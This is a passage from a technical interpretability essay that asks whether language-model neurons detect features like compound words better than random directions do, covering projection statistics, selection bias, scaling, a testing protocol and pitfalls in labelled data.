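The crossover at 512 does not depend on D, because D cancels from both sides, but the size of the gap does. For a feature with a dedicated neuron, the gap in F1 is 0.18 at D = 1, because the feature is so faint that even its own neuron often fails to detect it. The gap grows to 0.64 at D = 10, then shrinks to 0.03 at D = 100 because the best random direction reaches 0.97. One feature can therefore have a larger gap than another without being any better aligned with the neurons.

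### Broad shifts make random directions look good

Real neurons differ in how much they vary, and they are correlated. For a general Σ, the average of wᵀΣw over random weights is the trace of Σ, written tr Σ, which is the sum of the neurons' variances. If the actual value is always close to this average, then

separation ≈ |z| √(|δ|² / tr Σ).

The average depends on the neurons' variances but not on the correlations between them. A neuron unrelated to the feature still adds its full variance to the denominator, so a few neurons with very large activations can lower the score of every random direction unless the experimenter standardises the neurons first.

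The ratio |δ|² / tr Σ compares the size of the shift between the classes with the total noise in the layer. In the example with D = 10, it was 100/8,192, or about 0.012. If the ratio were 0.25, the best random direction would have a separation of 4 × 0.5 = 2, which means a balanced accuracy of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.68.

A ratio of 0.25 can arise without any neuron being particularly informative. This happens if every neuron's mean activation differs by half a standard deviation between the classes, as it might if the positives come from a different kind of text. Each neuron then has a balanced accuracy of only 0.60, while the best random direction reaches 0.84. The best random direction does better because it combines thousands of small shifts, using weights whose signs happen to match those of the shifts more often than not. Little luck is needed when the classes are far enough apart, since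 two sufficiently separated clusters usually stay apart under a random projection, as Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012) note in *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*.

The formula also predicts the shape of the random curve in a chart of the top 50 scores. The fiftieth-largest |z| among 8,192 draws is about 2.7, compared with 4.0 for the largest. In the example with D = 10, F1 would fall only from 0.36 to 0.34 over the top 50 random directions. With a ratio of 0.25, it would fall from 0.68 to 0.55. A random curve that starts far above 0.36 therefore suggests that the whole layer responds differently to the two classes, and its neurons have to be compared with that higher curve.

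### When the variance is concentrated

The general formula assumes that the variance is spread over many dimensions. If a single dimension held nearly all of it, a random direction that gave that dimension little weight would contain little of the noise and could have a much larger separation than the formula predicts. One can check the assumption by computing (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²), an effective number of dimensions. It equals d when all the neurons are independent and equally variable, and 1 when all the variance lies along one line.

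In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) measured the variances of real networks' activations along their principal axes, which are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. These variances fell off roughly as a power of their rank. In an image network, the exponent was a little below −1 in the first layers, rose above −1 in the middle and dropped steeply at the end. In a large language model, it stayed above −1 at every depth, so the variance was less concentrated than it would be at −1.

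For a layer of 8,192 neurons, an exponent of −0.7 corresponds to an effective number of dimensions of about 730. At −1, the number is only 56. That sounds alarming, but even then the standard deviation along a random direction would typically differ by only about 10% from the value in the formula. The approximation should therefore be adequate for a rough estimate, though less reliable for the extreme directions that a search picks out. (These eigenvalues describe all the activations together, whereas Σ describes variation within a class. The two are close unless the shift between the classes accounts for much of the variance.)

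### Why random mixtures look Gaussian

The formula for balanced accuracy also assumes that each class is Gaussian along the chosen direction. There is good reason to expect this for random directions, because a sum of many independent contributions, none of which dominates, tends towards a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved more generally that under suitable conditions most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, even if the original data are far from Gaussian.

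Dasgupta and colleagues give an example that resembles a layer of perfectly specialised neurons. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, for instance, each input would activate its own neuron and leave the others at zero. This code is very easy to read one neuron at a time. Along a random direction, however, each input's value is the weight on its neuron multiplied by a constant. The experimenter drew those weights from a Gaussian, so the 1,000 values look like Gaussian draws too.

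Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) showed in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* that most projections approach a single Gaussian if and only if the data vectors have nearly equal lengths and any two of them are nearly perpendicular. When the lengths vary, most projections approach a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre but different widths.

Such mixtures are likely in a layer where few neurons are active at once. In one of Dümbgen and Zerial's examples, each coordinate is usually zero and occasionally takes a fixed large value, so the number of active coordinates varies from one data point to the next. If the coordinates are neurons, the projection of an input with four active neurons onto a random direction comes from a Gaussian twice as wide as for an input with one. This width depends on how many neurons are active, but hardly at all on which ones. A threshold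 on the projection can make little use of the width, because widening a distribution moves as many values down as up.

The original theorem described a limit, and *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) later provided versions for a fixed number of points and dimensions. Dasgupta and colleagues bound the difference between an interval's probability under a projection and its probability under the corresponding Gaussian mixture. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is about 0.1 for 8,192 evenly spread dimensions, and about 0.01 for some data with independent coordinates. They also examined images of the handwritten digit 1, word counts from news articles about Canada, and recordings of the sound "s". Most random projections of these data looked like Gaussian mixtures, but judging by the directions with the most variance, some other projections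 did not.

In the neuron test, these results apply only within each class, with activations measured from the class mean, because two well-separated classes still form two bumps when projected, as in the clustered data above.

A random direction hides a rare, sharp response because projections onto it tend towards a Gaussian. Suppose that one neuron jumps by 10 on "social security" and stays near zero otherwise, while each of the other 8,191 neurons has a standard deviation of 1. In a random mixture with weights of around 1, the jump moves the total by about 10, but the other neurons make it vary by about 90. Even an unlikely weight of 4 would move the total by only 40. The neuron's own histogram would show two separate groups, but a histogram along the random direction would show one smooth bump with the "social security" passages inside it.

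*Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008) concludes that, since most projections are approximately Gaussian, the interesting ones are far from Gaussian. A neuron that is inactive on nearly all text and strongly active on a few phrases is such a projection. A layer can still have sharp responses like this when a set of random projections looks Gaussian. Dümbgen and Zerial warn more generally against believing that data are Gaussian because several projections look normal.

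### Where the Gaussian model fails

The Gaussian model is therefore much safer for random directions than for neurons. The GELU maps strongly negative pre-activations to values close to zero, so a neuron's activations form an enormous spike there. Partly for this reason, Gurnee and colleagues often plotted the values before the GELU. A distribution with a spike and a long tail on one side is not even roughly Gaussian, and its mean and variance are little help in predicting how well a threshold would work.

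A neuron might have an activation of 0 on every negative, 1 on 90% of the positives, and 21 on the other 10%. Its activations on the positives then have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 6. Averaging the variances of the two classes gives a separation of only 0.71, for which the Gaussian formula predicts a balanced accuracy of 0.64. Yet any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies every example correctly. The halfway threshold of 1.5 misses 90% of the positives, but logistic regression can find a better one.

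The formula can also overestimate balanced accuracy. For a neuron that fires equally strongly on one positive in ten, and never on a negative, it predicts 0.59. The neuron can achieve at most 0.55, because it doesn't fire on the other 90% of the positives and so can't separate them from the negatives.

These errors make the crossover at 512 neurons only a rough guide. Suppose that 1,000 neurons all respond like the one with activations of 1 and 21, after every neuron in the layer is rescaled to have the same variance within a class. This is almost twice the crossover number, so the Gaussian model predicts that random directions will classify better than single neurons. In fact, each of the 1,000 neurons would classify perfectly, while the best random direction would reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.69.

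## Selection, scaling and the choice of random baseline

In the calculations above, the best direction was the one that truly fits the feature best. An experimenter has to pick it from a limited number of labelled passages, so part of the winner's score is luck. The gap also depends on the units in which one mixes the activations, on the rule that ranks the coordinates, and on whether the mixing comes before or after the nonlinearity. Any of these can widen or narrow the gap without any change in how the network represents the feature. (As before, numbers without a named source are calculations for simplified cases.)

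### The best of thousands

Suppose a dataset has 100 positives and 400 negatives, and no neuron contains any information about the feature. A convenient score here is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random positive has a higher activation than a random negative. It needs no threshold and equals 0.5 for an uninformative neuron. With P positives and N negatives, chance moves it around 0.5 with a standard error of

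√((P + N + 1) / (12PN)),

which is 0.032 here. A classifier can use a neuron in either direction, so deviations below 0.5 count as much as deviations above it. The largest of 8,192 independent deviations averages about four standard errors, by the same best-of-many reasoning as for random directions. The best neuron therefore reaches an AUC of about 0.63 on the data used to choose it, and someone who saw only that neuron would take it for a weak detector.

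Each compound word has 2,000 positives and 8,000 negatives, so the standard error is only 0.007 and the best uninformative neuron reaches 0.53. This kind of luck can't explain near-perfect detectors, but it is a bigger worry for rare features with few labelled examples.

The figure of 0.63 applies to independent neurons. If the layer consisted of 1,024 groups of eight identical neurons, the search would have only 1,024 different tries, and the best AUC would be about 0.61. Real neurons are not exact copies, but correlations between them also reduce the effective number of tries.

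Random mixtures are less affected. In the layer of copies, each mixture adds up the eight weights in every group, so it becomes a random mixture of the 1,024 distinct signals. These mixtures are still almost uncorrelated with each other, so 8,192 of them amount to nearly 8,192 independent tries, and their best AUC stays near 0.63. Random directions could therefore beat neurons on the selection data even when neither detects the feature.

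The remedy is to score the winner on passages that were not used to choose it. An uninformative winner then averages 0.5 in either basis, however many candidates were searched. The cleanest design has a selection set for ranking the coordinates, a fitting set for training the classifiers and a test set for scoring them. A classifier on one coordinate has only two parameters to fit, so selection and fitting can share data with little harm. Sharing does more harm to a probe on 100 coordinates. Some of the 100 were selected because noise made them look informative, and the same noise then leads the fit to give them weight. The test score is still unbiased, but the probe is worse than the data allow.

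Passages from one document also resemble each other, so the split should put all of a document's passages on the same side. When comparing model activations with brain scans, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* takes this precaution by leaving out entire text passages at a time in cross-validation.

Selecting classifiers by test score inflates the scores of those selected. Gurnee and colleagues fitted 100 classifiers in each basis and reported out-of-sample F1 for the top 50, so they apparently ranked the classifiers by test score. If they held out a fifth of the passages, the best of 100 uninformative coordinates would have a test AUC of about 0.54. Selection inflates scores in both bases, but not equally. A neuron far ahead of the rest would rank first regardless of chance, whereas random directions have similar true scores, so the top one usually ranks first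 because of chance variation in the test set. The effect is small and, if anything, makes the reported gap between the bases too narrow.

Kearney (2023) made a similar choice in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, a master's thesis that compares six sets of directions in GPT2-medium, including the input weights of the MLP neurons and the coordinate axes of the residual stream. For each concept, Kearney set thresholds on 5,000 examples, measured accuracy on 5,000 others, and appears to have picked the direction in each set with the best accuracy on the second 5,000. With this method, the best of 4,096 uninformative directions would reach about 0.53 by luck. In the first two layers, the scores for whether a token is the second to last in its sentence range from 0.53 to 0.58, so the lowest are no better than luck. For whether a token is a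 repeat, the differences between sets are much too large to be luck. After the attention module of layer 5, the best neuron input weights reach 0.94 and the best residual coordinate 0.62.

### Raw, standardised and whitened activations

Multiplying a neuron's activation by ten does not affect a classifier on that neuron alone, because the threshold can scale by the same factor. But it changes every mixture that includes the neuron.

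Suppose one neuron is uninformative and has a standard deviation of 10, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and a separation of 4. They vary independently. Their sum has class means 4 apart and a standard deviation of √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05, so its separation is 0.40. Standardising the neurons first, by dividing each by its standard deviation, raises the sum's separation to 4/√2 ≈ 2.83. The informative neuron has a balanced accuracy of 0.98 in both cases, but the sum's rises from 0.58 to 0.92, so most of the gap in the raw data came from the uninformative neuron's larger scale.

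Standardising doesn't always help the mixture. If the neuron with a standard deviation of 10 is the informative one, again with a separation of 4, the raw sum has a separation of 3.98, and standardising reduces it to 2.83. A raw baseline therefore isn't necessarily too weak, because its strength depends on which neurons have large activations.

Whitening removes the correlations between neurons as well as the differences in scale. It multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the within-class covariance matrix, so that every direction has a variance of 1 within a class. For example, two neurons might both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, with a feature that raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Each neuron has a separation of 1, but their difference has a separation of 10, because subtraction cancels almost all the shared noise.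 Standardising changes nothing because both neurons already have a standard deviation of 1, and the median random mixture has a separation of 1, the same as each neuron. After whitening, the median is 7.1. A whitened baseline would correctly show that this feature does not lie along a neuron, which a standardised baseline would often fail to show.

In a layer of 8,192 neurons, the earlier formula for random directions gives the best random separation in each case:

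| Activations before mixing | Separation of the best random direction |
|---|---|
| Raw | 4 × √(\|δ\|² / tr Σ) |
| Standardised | 4 × the root mean square of the single neurons' separations |
| Whitened | 4 × D/√d, where D is the separation of an ideal dense probe |

Within the limits of the formula, a positive gap in the standardised row means that the best neuron's separation is more than four times the root mean square separation over the whole layer. An experimenter can therefore estimate the random baseline from the neurons' own statistics before drawing any random directions.

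Each row corresponds to a different null hypothesis. With raw activations, the hypothesis is that neurons do no better than arbitrary directions when each neuron keeps its existing scale. These scales are partly arbitrary. In a ReLU layer, one can double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing what the network computes, so two equivalent networks can have different raw gaps. Standardising removes this ambiguity, and the test is then whether the best neuron beats mixtures to which every neuron contributes the same amount of noise.

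Of these baselines, only whitening does not depend on the neuron basis, since any invertible change of coordinates gives the same distribution of random scores. It is also the hardest to carry out. If 80% of a compound word's 10,000 passages are used for training, those 8,000 passages are too few for the estimated covariance matrix of 8,192 neurons to have an inverse. Whitening would then need many more passages, or a correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. It also magnifies directions with very little variance, which the rest of the network may ignore.

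Standardising seems the best default, with the raw result reported alongside it. Gurnee and colleagues mention no rescaling, so their comparison seems to be raw, and we don't know how their gap would change after standardising. Rotations of the residual stream raise the same concern because a few of its coordinates are extreme.

### Ranking the candidates

Scale matters again when the experimenter ranks the coordinates by the raw difference between class means. A neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a separation of 4 is an excellent detector, but its class means differ by only 0.4. It would rank below a nearly useless neuron with a standard deviation of 10 and a separation of 0.05, whose class means differ by 0.5. If there were a hundred such nearly useless neurons, they would fill all 100 places and the excellent detector would not be selected.

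Each random direction mixes all the neurons with similar weights, so the random directions all have nearly the same standard deviation, and ranking them by mean difference is almost the same as ranking them by separation. The filter is therefore unlikely to discard the best random direction, though it can discard the best neuron. This puts the neurons at a disadvantage, so correcting it could only widen the gap that Gurnee and colleagues found.

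Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of selection methods may understate how much ranking by mean difference handicaps neurons with small activations. Before comparing any methods, they kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer, which is one in eight for Pythia-1B. One of the methods, the F-statistic, is the ratio of the variation between classes to the variation within them, so it does not depend on a neuron's scale. With one neuron, it reaches an average F1 of 0.832, the same as the mean difference. This suggests that the handicap is small, but if the filter had removed a good neuron with small activations, the F-statistic could not have selected it.

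The filter may also partly explain why a neuron picked at random has a surprisingly high F1 of 0.573 in the same comparison. Gurnee and colleagues applied the filter in all these experiments. If that includes the random picks, they came from the most promising eighth of a Pythia-1B layer, not the whole layer.

It is unclear whether the compound-word experiment used the absolute or the signed mean difference. The choice hardly matters for the random directions, because the signed version discards the half with negative differences, which lowers the best separation by only about 4%. Among neurons, the signed version excludes those that switch off on the phrase. These are probably rare among the best detectors, since a two-word phrase is absent from nearly all text and such a neuron would have to be active almost everywhere else.

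Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argue that the usual way of evaluating a neuron ranking confuses its quality with that of the probe. Researchers would train a probe, rank the neurons by it, and then measure how well the same probe did on the top-ranked neurons. A strong probe can therefore score higher on a bad selection than a weak probe does on a good one.

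To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier, Antverg and Belinkov tested seven rankings, each with a linear classifier and with one that assumes Gaussian activations. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, an older language model, and predicted grammatical attributes such as tense and gender from the 768 coordinates of its word representations, which are not neurons in the strict sense used here. Three of the rankings ordered the coordinates by the weights of a linear probe, by a greedy search with the Gaussian classifier, and by absolute mean difference. Another three reversed these orders, and the last was random.

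In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, every proper ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one, as one would hope. In the others, one classifier with a random or even reversed ranking outperformed the other classifier with its own supposedly best ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better because it was better at memorising which words had which label. In other cases it did worse than always guessing the most common label, because few or none of the informative coordinates were Gaussian.

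That last failure matters for the neuron test because random mixtures look roughly Gaussian and neurons usually don't. A classifier or ranking that assumes Gaussian activations would therefore favour the random directions. Using the same classifier in both bases is necessary, but it isn't enough if the classifier suits one basis better. Logistic regression on one coordinate is safer because it only places a threshold, although that threshold can be poor when the activations are very skewed.

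The choice of ranking method may not much change which neurons are selected. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, found that different methods share over 60% of their rankings for the most important neurons, and that ranking by mean difference agrees best with the others. This agreement is limited evidence that the rankings are correct, since several methods can share a preference for large activations. Mean difference is still used for newer kinds of units: *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* uses it to choose 16 or 128 outputs of a sparse autoencoder on 113 classification datasets.

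For single coordinates, the simplest solution is to rank by AUC on the selection set and drop the filter. AUC does not depend on scale or assume a Gaussian distribution. The earlier example neuron, with activations of 1 and 21, gets an AUC of 1 despite its poor separation.

### Gaussian or orthogonal matrices

A random orthogonal matrix has perpendicular columns of length 1, like the neuron axes. With 8,192 neurons, the columns of a Gaussian matrix have nearly equal lengths and are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.01 between any two. Each column of either matrix points in a uniformly random direction, so the two matrices are practically interchangeable for classifiers that use one coordinate.

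Orthogonal and Gaussian random matrices differ as baselines for probes that use many coordinates. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so a dense probe with the usual penalty on squared weights performs identically before and after the change of basis. A Gaussian matrix of this size stretches some directions tens of thousands of times more than others. The same penalty then weighs much more heavily on some probes than on others, which can create a difference in loss unrelated to neurons. Orthogonal matrices are therefore the better choice for curves that run from one coordinate to thousands.

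The number of random bases deserves more attention than their type. The largest |z| varies between bases with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so five bases give a decent estimate of its average. But if neurons were another random basis, they would beat all five with a probability of one in six. A win on a single phrase in a single layer is therefore weak evidence, and much of the support for the compound-word result comes from its consistency across phrases and layers. With 99 random bases, the probability would fall to one in a hundred, and each additional basis requires little more than another matrix multiplication.

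### What the nonlinearity and training each contribute

Gurnee and colleagues mixed the activations of a trained network after the GELU. This is the right way to test whether neurons are better than other directions in the layer's output, but it can't show why they are better, because neurons differ from the mixtures in two ways. The GELU acted on each neuron individually, and training shaped the neurons' input weights.

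The nonlinearity can produce a small gap between the best neuron and the best mixture without any training, so such a gap isn't evidence that the network learned to align features with neurons. In a ReLU layer with random weights and no biases, a neuron's output exceeds zero exactly when its pre-activation does, so a classifier with its threshold at zero loses nothing to the ReLU. A mixture of outputs loses some separation. When a feature slightly shifts the layer's input, the ReLU halves the resulting shift in each neuron's mean but only reduces the neuron's standard deviation to 0.58 of its original value, so a typical mixture keeps 0.5/0.58, or 86%, of its separation. The best neuron's effective separation is therefore about 17% higher than the best mixture's. If the neuron's separation is 1, its balanced accuracy is 0.69, compared with 0.67 for the mixture.

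One control mixes the pre-activations before applying the nonlinearity, replacing σ(z) with σ(Rz) for a random orthogonal matrix R. Both sets of coordinates then consist of thresholded units, so any remaining gap between them must come from the particular input weights that training produced. In Pythia-1B, the 8,192 pre-activations are linear functions of an input with 2,048 entries, so each mixture is a unit with new random input weights.

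Mixing pre-activations at random can change how often units are active. Suppose every pre-activation has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so that each neuron is active on about 2% of inputs. A random mixture adds these means with random signs, so its mean can be several standard deviations above or below zero. Some mixed units would nearly always be active and others hardly ever. To keep the comparison fair, one can shift each mixed unit's bias so that the unit is active as often as one of the original neurons.

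Brown and colleagues rotated pre-activations in this way but measured the retrained network's accuracy instead of what single units detect. When they rotated only one layer at a time, accuracy again fell significantly. The drop was larger in deeper layers, and the first few layers were relatively resistant. We therefore shouldn't assume that a rotation matters equally in every layer, especially since the compound-word experiment used early layers. However, this result comes from a small image network and may not carry over.

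Kearney's thesis also addresses the pre-activation question, since it scores the neurons' input directions without applying the GELU. Their advantage over the residual coordinates on repeated tokens must therefore come from the learned weights. The best neuron was selected from 4,096 candidates and the best coordinate from only 1,024, but a pool of 4,096 would raise the coordinates' accuracy only from 0.62 to about 0.63, and the neurons reached 0.94. Kearney did not test an equally large set of random directions, so it is unclear how much better the neurons are than random directions.

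Another way to study the nonlinearity is to make it act along directions other than the coordinate axes, as *The Spotlight Resonance Method* does in a small digit-recognition network. After training, the activations cluster around those directions. They show no such alignment with random directions and only a small peak at the coordinate axes, which may be a coincidence. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity determines where the alignment occurs, at least in a network of this size. However, the paper measures the angular distribution of the activations, not how well a single direction predicts a feature.

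The remaining control is to run the same test on an untrained network. Any gap between neurons and random projections there comes from the architecture and the initial weights, and any additional gap in the trained network comes from training. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, the original axes of an untrained Pythia model have a small, statistically insignificant advantage over rotated ones, and the advantage grows late in training. This suggests that training causes most of the alignment in the hidden states, but the nonlinearity could contribute more to alignment in the MLP neurons.

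An untrained network may also show no gap between neurons and mixtures because it contains so little information about "social security" that both perform near chance. A fair comparison needs a feature that the trained and untrained networks both encode well, such as the identity of the current token. One can also compare the networks by the ratio of the best neuron's separation to the best mixture's, which depends much less on the total amount of information than a difference in F1 does.

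No published study appears to have run the single-neuron test with mixed pre-activations, or on the MLP neurons of an untrained language model. The compound-word gap is therefore evidence that neurons are better than random directions, but it does not show how much of the advantage comes from learned alignment.

### A protocol

The following choices would avoid most of these problems:

1. Choose the layers and features in advance. Split the passages into selection, fitting and test sets, keeping each document in one set.
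2. Remove neurons that never vary, and divide the others by their within-class standard deviation on the selection set.
3. Draw at least 99 random orthogonal matrices, each with as many directions as there are remaining neurons. Apply them to the standardised activations, and repeat the analysis with raw ones.
4. In every basis, rank all the coordinates by how far their AUC on the selection set is from 0.5, in either direction.
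5. Train the same one-coordinate classifier on the fitting set for each of the top 50 coordinates, and score it once on the test set. Keep the order from the selection set.
6. Report the best neuron's score, the range of the best random scores over all the bases, and the score of a dense probe, which indicates how much information the layer contains.
7. Repeat the comparison with pre-activation mixtures that match the neurons' activation rates, and in an untrained copy of the model with a feature that both versions encode.

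## How the labelled data can mislead

A careful protocol makes the comparison between neurons and random directions fair, but the labelled examples determine what the comparison is about. A probe only has to separate the positives from the negatives. Any property that differs between the two groups will do, whether or not it is the one that the label names. (As before, numbers without a named source are calculations for simplified cases.)

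### Choosing the negatives

Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political, such as "The Democratic Party", separates politicians from other people as well as a true politician neuron would. If the negative examples are random tokens, very few of them are names, so a neuron that responds to any person does nearly as well as a politician neuron.

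Suppose a dataset has 2,000 politicians' names and 8,000 negatives, and three imaginary neurons each respond perfectly to one property. Their F1 scores depend heavily on the negatives:

| Negatives | Politician neuron | Political-text neuron | Person neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's names | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Random tokens (1% other names, 1% other political words) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
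| Half other names, half other political words | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the mixed negatives distinguish the politician neuron from both other neurons. The compound-word dataset also uses mixed negatives, half sharing the phrase's first word and half its second.

Gurnee and colleagues' occupation data contain only people, so by their own argument a neuron for political text could pass as a politician neuron. They did limit the influence of any one celebrity by including each name at most three times, and they probed only the surname tokens because first names correlate with properties such as gender.

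The same weakness affected their probes for types of athlete, where the negatives were athletes from other sports. They averaged each winning neuron's activations for every token in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons responded to words about a sport in general, including the names of its players, while the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

### Cues from the surrounding text

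Gurnee and colleagues think the gap between single neurons and random directions on compound words would be larger on a harder task. Their probes only have to distinguish a phrase from word pairs that share one of its words, and topical cues such as medical vocabulary help random directions do this. These cues add little to a neuron that already detects the phrase almost perfectly, so the gap narrows.

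This reasoning is plausible, but a topic can also have its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that respond almost exclusively to French, to Go code or to US patents. If a neuron for medical text scored higher than the random projections on "blood pressure", the gap would be real, but it would reflect the neuron's response to medical text rather than to the phrase. A harder dataset would also lower the neurons' scores, because it would include unrelated phrases to which they respond. The gap would widen only if the random projections' scores fell more, and nobody appears to have measured that.

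One could measure the contextual cue by deleting the last two tokens of every passage and training a classifier on the remaining words instead of on activations. A high score would mean that the phrase can be predicted from the topic.

Text-only classifiers of this kind also do well on other probing datasets. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels of thinking. A classifier using only word statistics reaches 73% accuracy, compared with 90% for the probes and 16.7% for guessing. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier detects jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) with an AUC of 0.98. Probes transferred to two models without new labels reach 0.93 and 0.67, but the word-based classifier had the advantage of labels.

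*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers obtain such a direction by subtracting the mean activation on ordinary prompts from the mean on prompts that announce a test, then score it on a standard set of 400 prompts. The "testing" examples in this set are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so word counts alone separate them with an AUC of 0.993.

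Noël also built directions with no information about testing, by randomly flipping the sign of each difference before averaging. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, measured by how far the best layer's AUC was from 0.5. A meaningless direction can score well on an easy dataset, so the neuron test needs random directions scored on the same data.

Even when a text-only baseline scores well, a probe may rely on different cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested this on 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes got all three labels of a query right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for three text-based classifiers. A similar check for "blood pressure" would include novels that mention it and medical passages that end in "blood test".

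Some spurious cues are narrow enough for a single unit to detect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found one output of a sparse autoencoder that separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation. The probe used only the last token, which was more often a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and a space in the human texts. In the neuron test, a cue like this could produce a large gap for the wrong feature. The compound-word dataset is less exposed to this problem because half the negatives share their last token with the positives.

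### When a polysemantic neuron looks dedicated

Narrow negatives can also make a neuron look more specialised than it is. A probe for "prime factors" has to reject pairs such as "prime minister" and "risk factors". Testing on these pairs wouldn't show that neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M (70M.L1.N111 in Gurnee and colleagues' notation) responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

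Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can be just as misleading. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of this neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who saw only those 20 would probably conclude that the neuron responds specifically to German words. Seeing how varied its responses are requires a broad sample of text that includes moderate activations.

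Random negatives can hide a neuron's response to a rare second feature. One neuron identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, but when Gurnee and colleagues looked at raw counts, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section titles for the rest.

Suppose a document of 1,024 tokens has 12 tokens in its title and 14 in section titles, and the neuron fires on all 26 and nowhere else. Then 46% of its activations are on the title. Section titles make up 1.4% of the other 1,012 tokens, so a dataset of 2,600 title tokens and 7,400 random other tokens would contain about 102 section-title tokens. Precision on that dataset would be 2,600/2,702 = 0.96, and F1 would be 0.98, compared with 0.63 on the whole document.

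The neuron may still pick out titles from this dataset far better than any random direction does, but that gap doesn't show that the neuron's function is to detect titles.

### Ceilings and averages

The gap between a neuron and random directions can disappear because the task is too easy. In the simplified layer of 8,192 neurons described earlier, one neuron has a separation of 10 and the best random direction has 0.44, which give AUCs of 1.00 and 0.62 on single tokens. If the feature is instead the language of a passage, the activations can be averaged over 100 tokens. When the noise is independent from token to token, this averaging makes it ten times smaller, so the separations rise to 100 and 4.4. Both AUCs are then above 0.999, though the network represents the feature exactly as before. The neuron's separation is still about 23 times larger than the random direction's, so reporting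 separations, or averaging over fewer tokens, would still show the difference.

Noise in neighbouring tokens is correlated, so real averages improve more slowly. But Gurnee and colleagues averaged over passages of up to 512 tokens when they probed for natural languages, programming languages and sources of text, so a test on those features could easily hit this ceiling. Noël hit a ceiling on a second dataset, of harmful and harmless requests, where the AUC was already close to 1. This compressed the margins, so Noël used that dataset only for the comparison with meaningless directions.

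Wrong labels can limit the accuracy that even a perfect neuron reaches. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. The models' majority vote differed from 25% of the labels, though an earlier check with native speakers had found only 13% disagreement. If the models were right, a neuron that detected grammaticality perfectly would reach only 75% accuracy on the original labels, and its lead over random directions would shrink.

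Averaging also hides which tokens a neuron responds to. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 on every French token, while another has an activation of 10 on French nouns, which make up a fifth of the tokens, and 0 elsewhere. Both average 2 over a long French passage, so the probe can't tell a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues examined the activations on individual tokens. They confirmed that their French neuron responds to French in general, though it also fires on French names in other languages. Many of their code neurons were inactive in comments.

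When activations are summarised by their maximum over a passage, the result for a random direction depends on whether the projection or the maximum comes first. The order doesn't matter for means, because the projection of the averages equals the average of the projections. For example, if two neurons have activations (3, 0) on one token and (0, 3) on another, their maxima add up to 6, but their sum is only 3 on each token. To treat both bases alike, one should project the activations at each token and then take the maximum.

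Kantamneni and colleagues show how much unequal treatment can affect a comparison between probes. Sparse autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when only the autoencoder probes used maxima over all tokens. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens, with a method suited to them.

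### Class balance

Unlike F1, AUC doesn't depend on the share of positives, because it compares one random positive with one random negative. Suppose that the best neuron has a separation of 3 and the best random direction has a separation of 1. With Gaussian activations and the threshold halfway between the class means, the scores are:

| Share of positives | F1, neuron | F1, random direction | Gap in F1 | Gap in AUC |
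|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The F1 gap between single neurons and random projections first grows and then shrinks as positives become rarer. The share of positives differs between Gurnee and colleagues' datasets, so a larger F1 gap for one group of features wouldn't show that those features align better with neurons. AUC is better for comparing groups.

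AUC has the opposite weakness, in that it barely changes when a neuron responds to too much. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. One test removed half of a correct description's positive labels at random, which should lower the score on a good measure. F1 passed both this test and a companion test with surplus labels, while AUC and the difference in class means each failed at least one.

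Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 1% of examples that have the feature. If half of those examples are mislabelled as negatives, the neuron's F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, but its AUC falls only to 0.997, because the mislabelled examples are a tiny fraction of the negatives. AUC is therefore suitable for ranking directions on the same data, as in the protocol above, but a high AUC is poor evidence that a neuron is dedicated to the feature. F1 is better evidence only if the dataset contains a realistic share of positives, which the title neuron's dataset did not.

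### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

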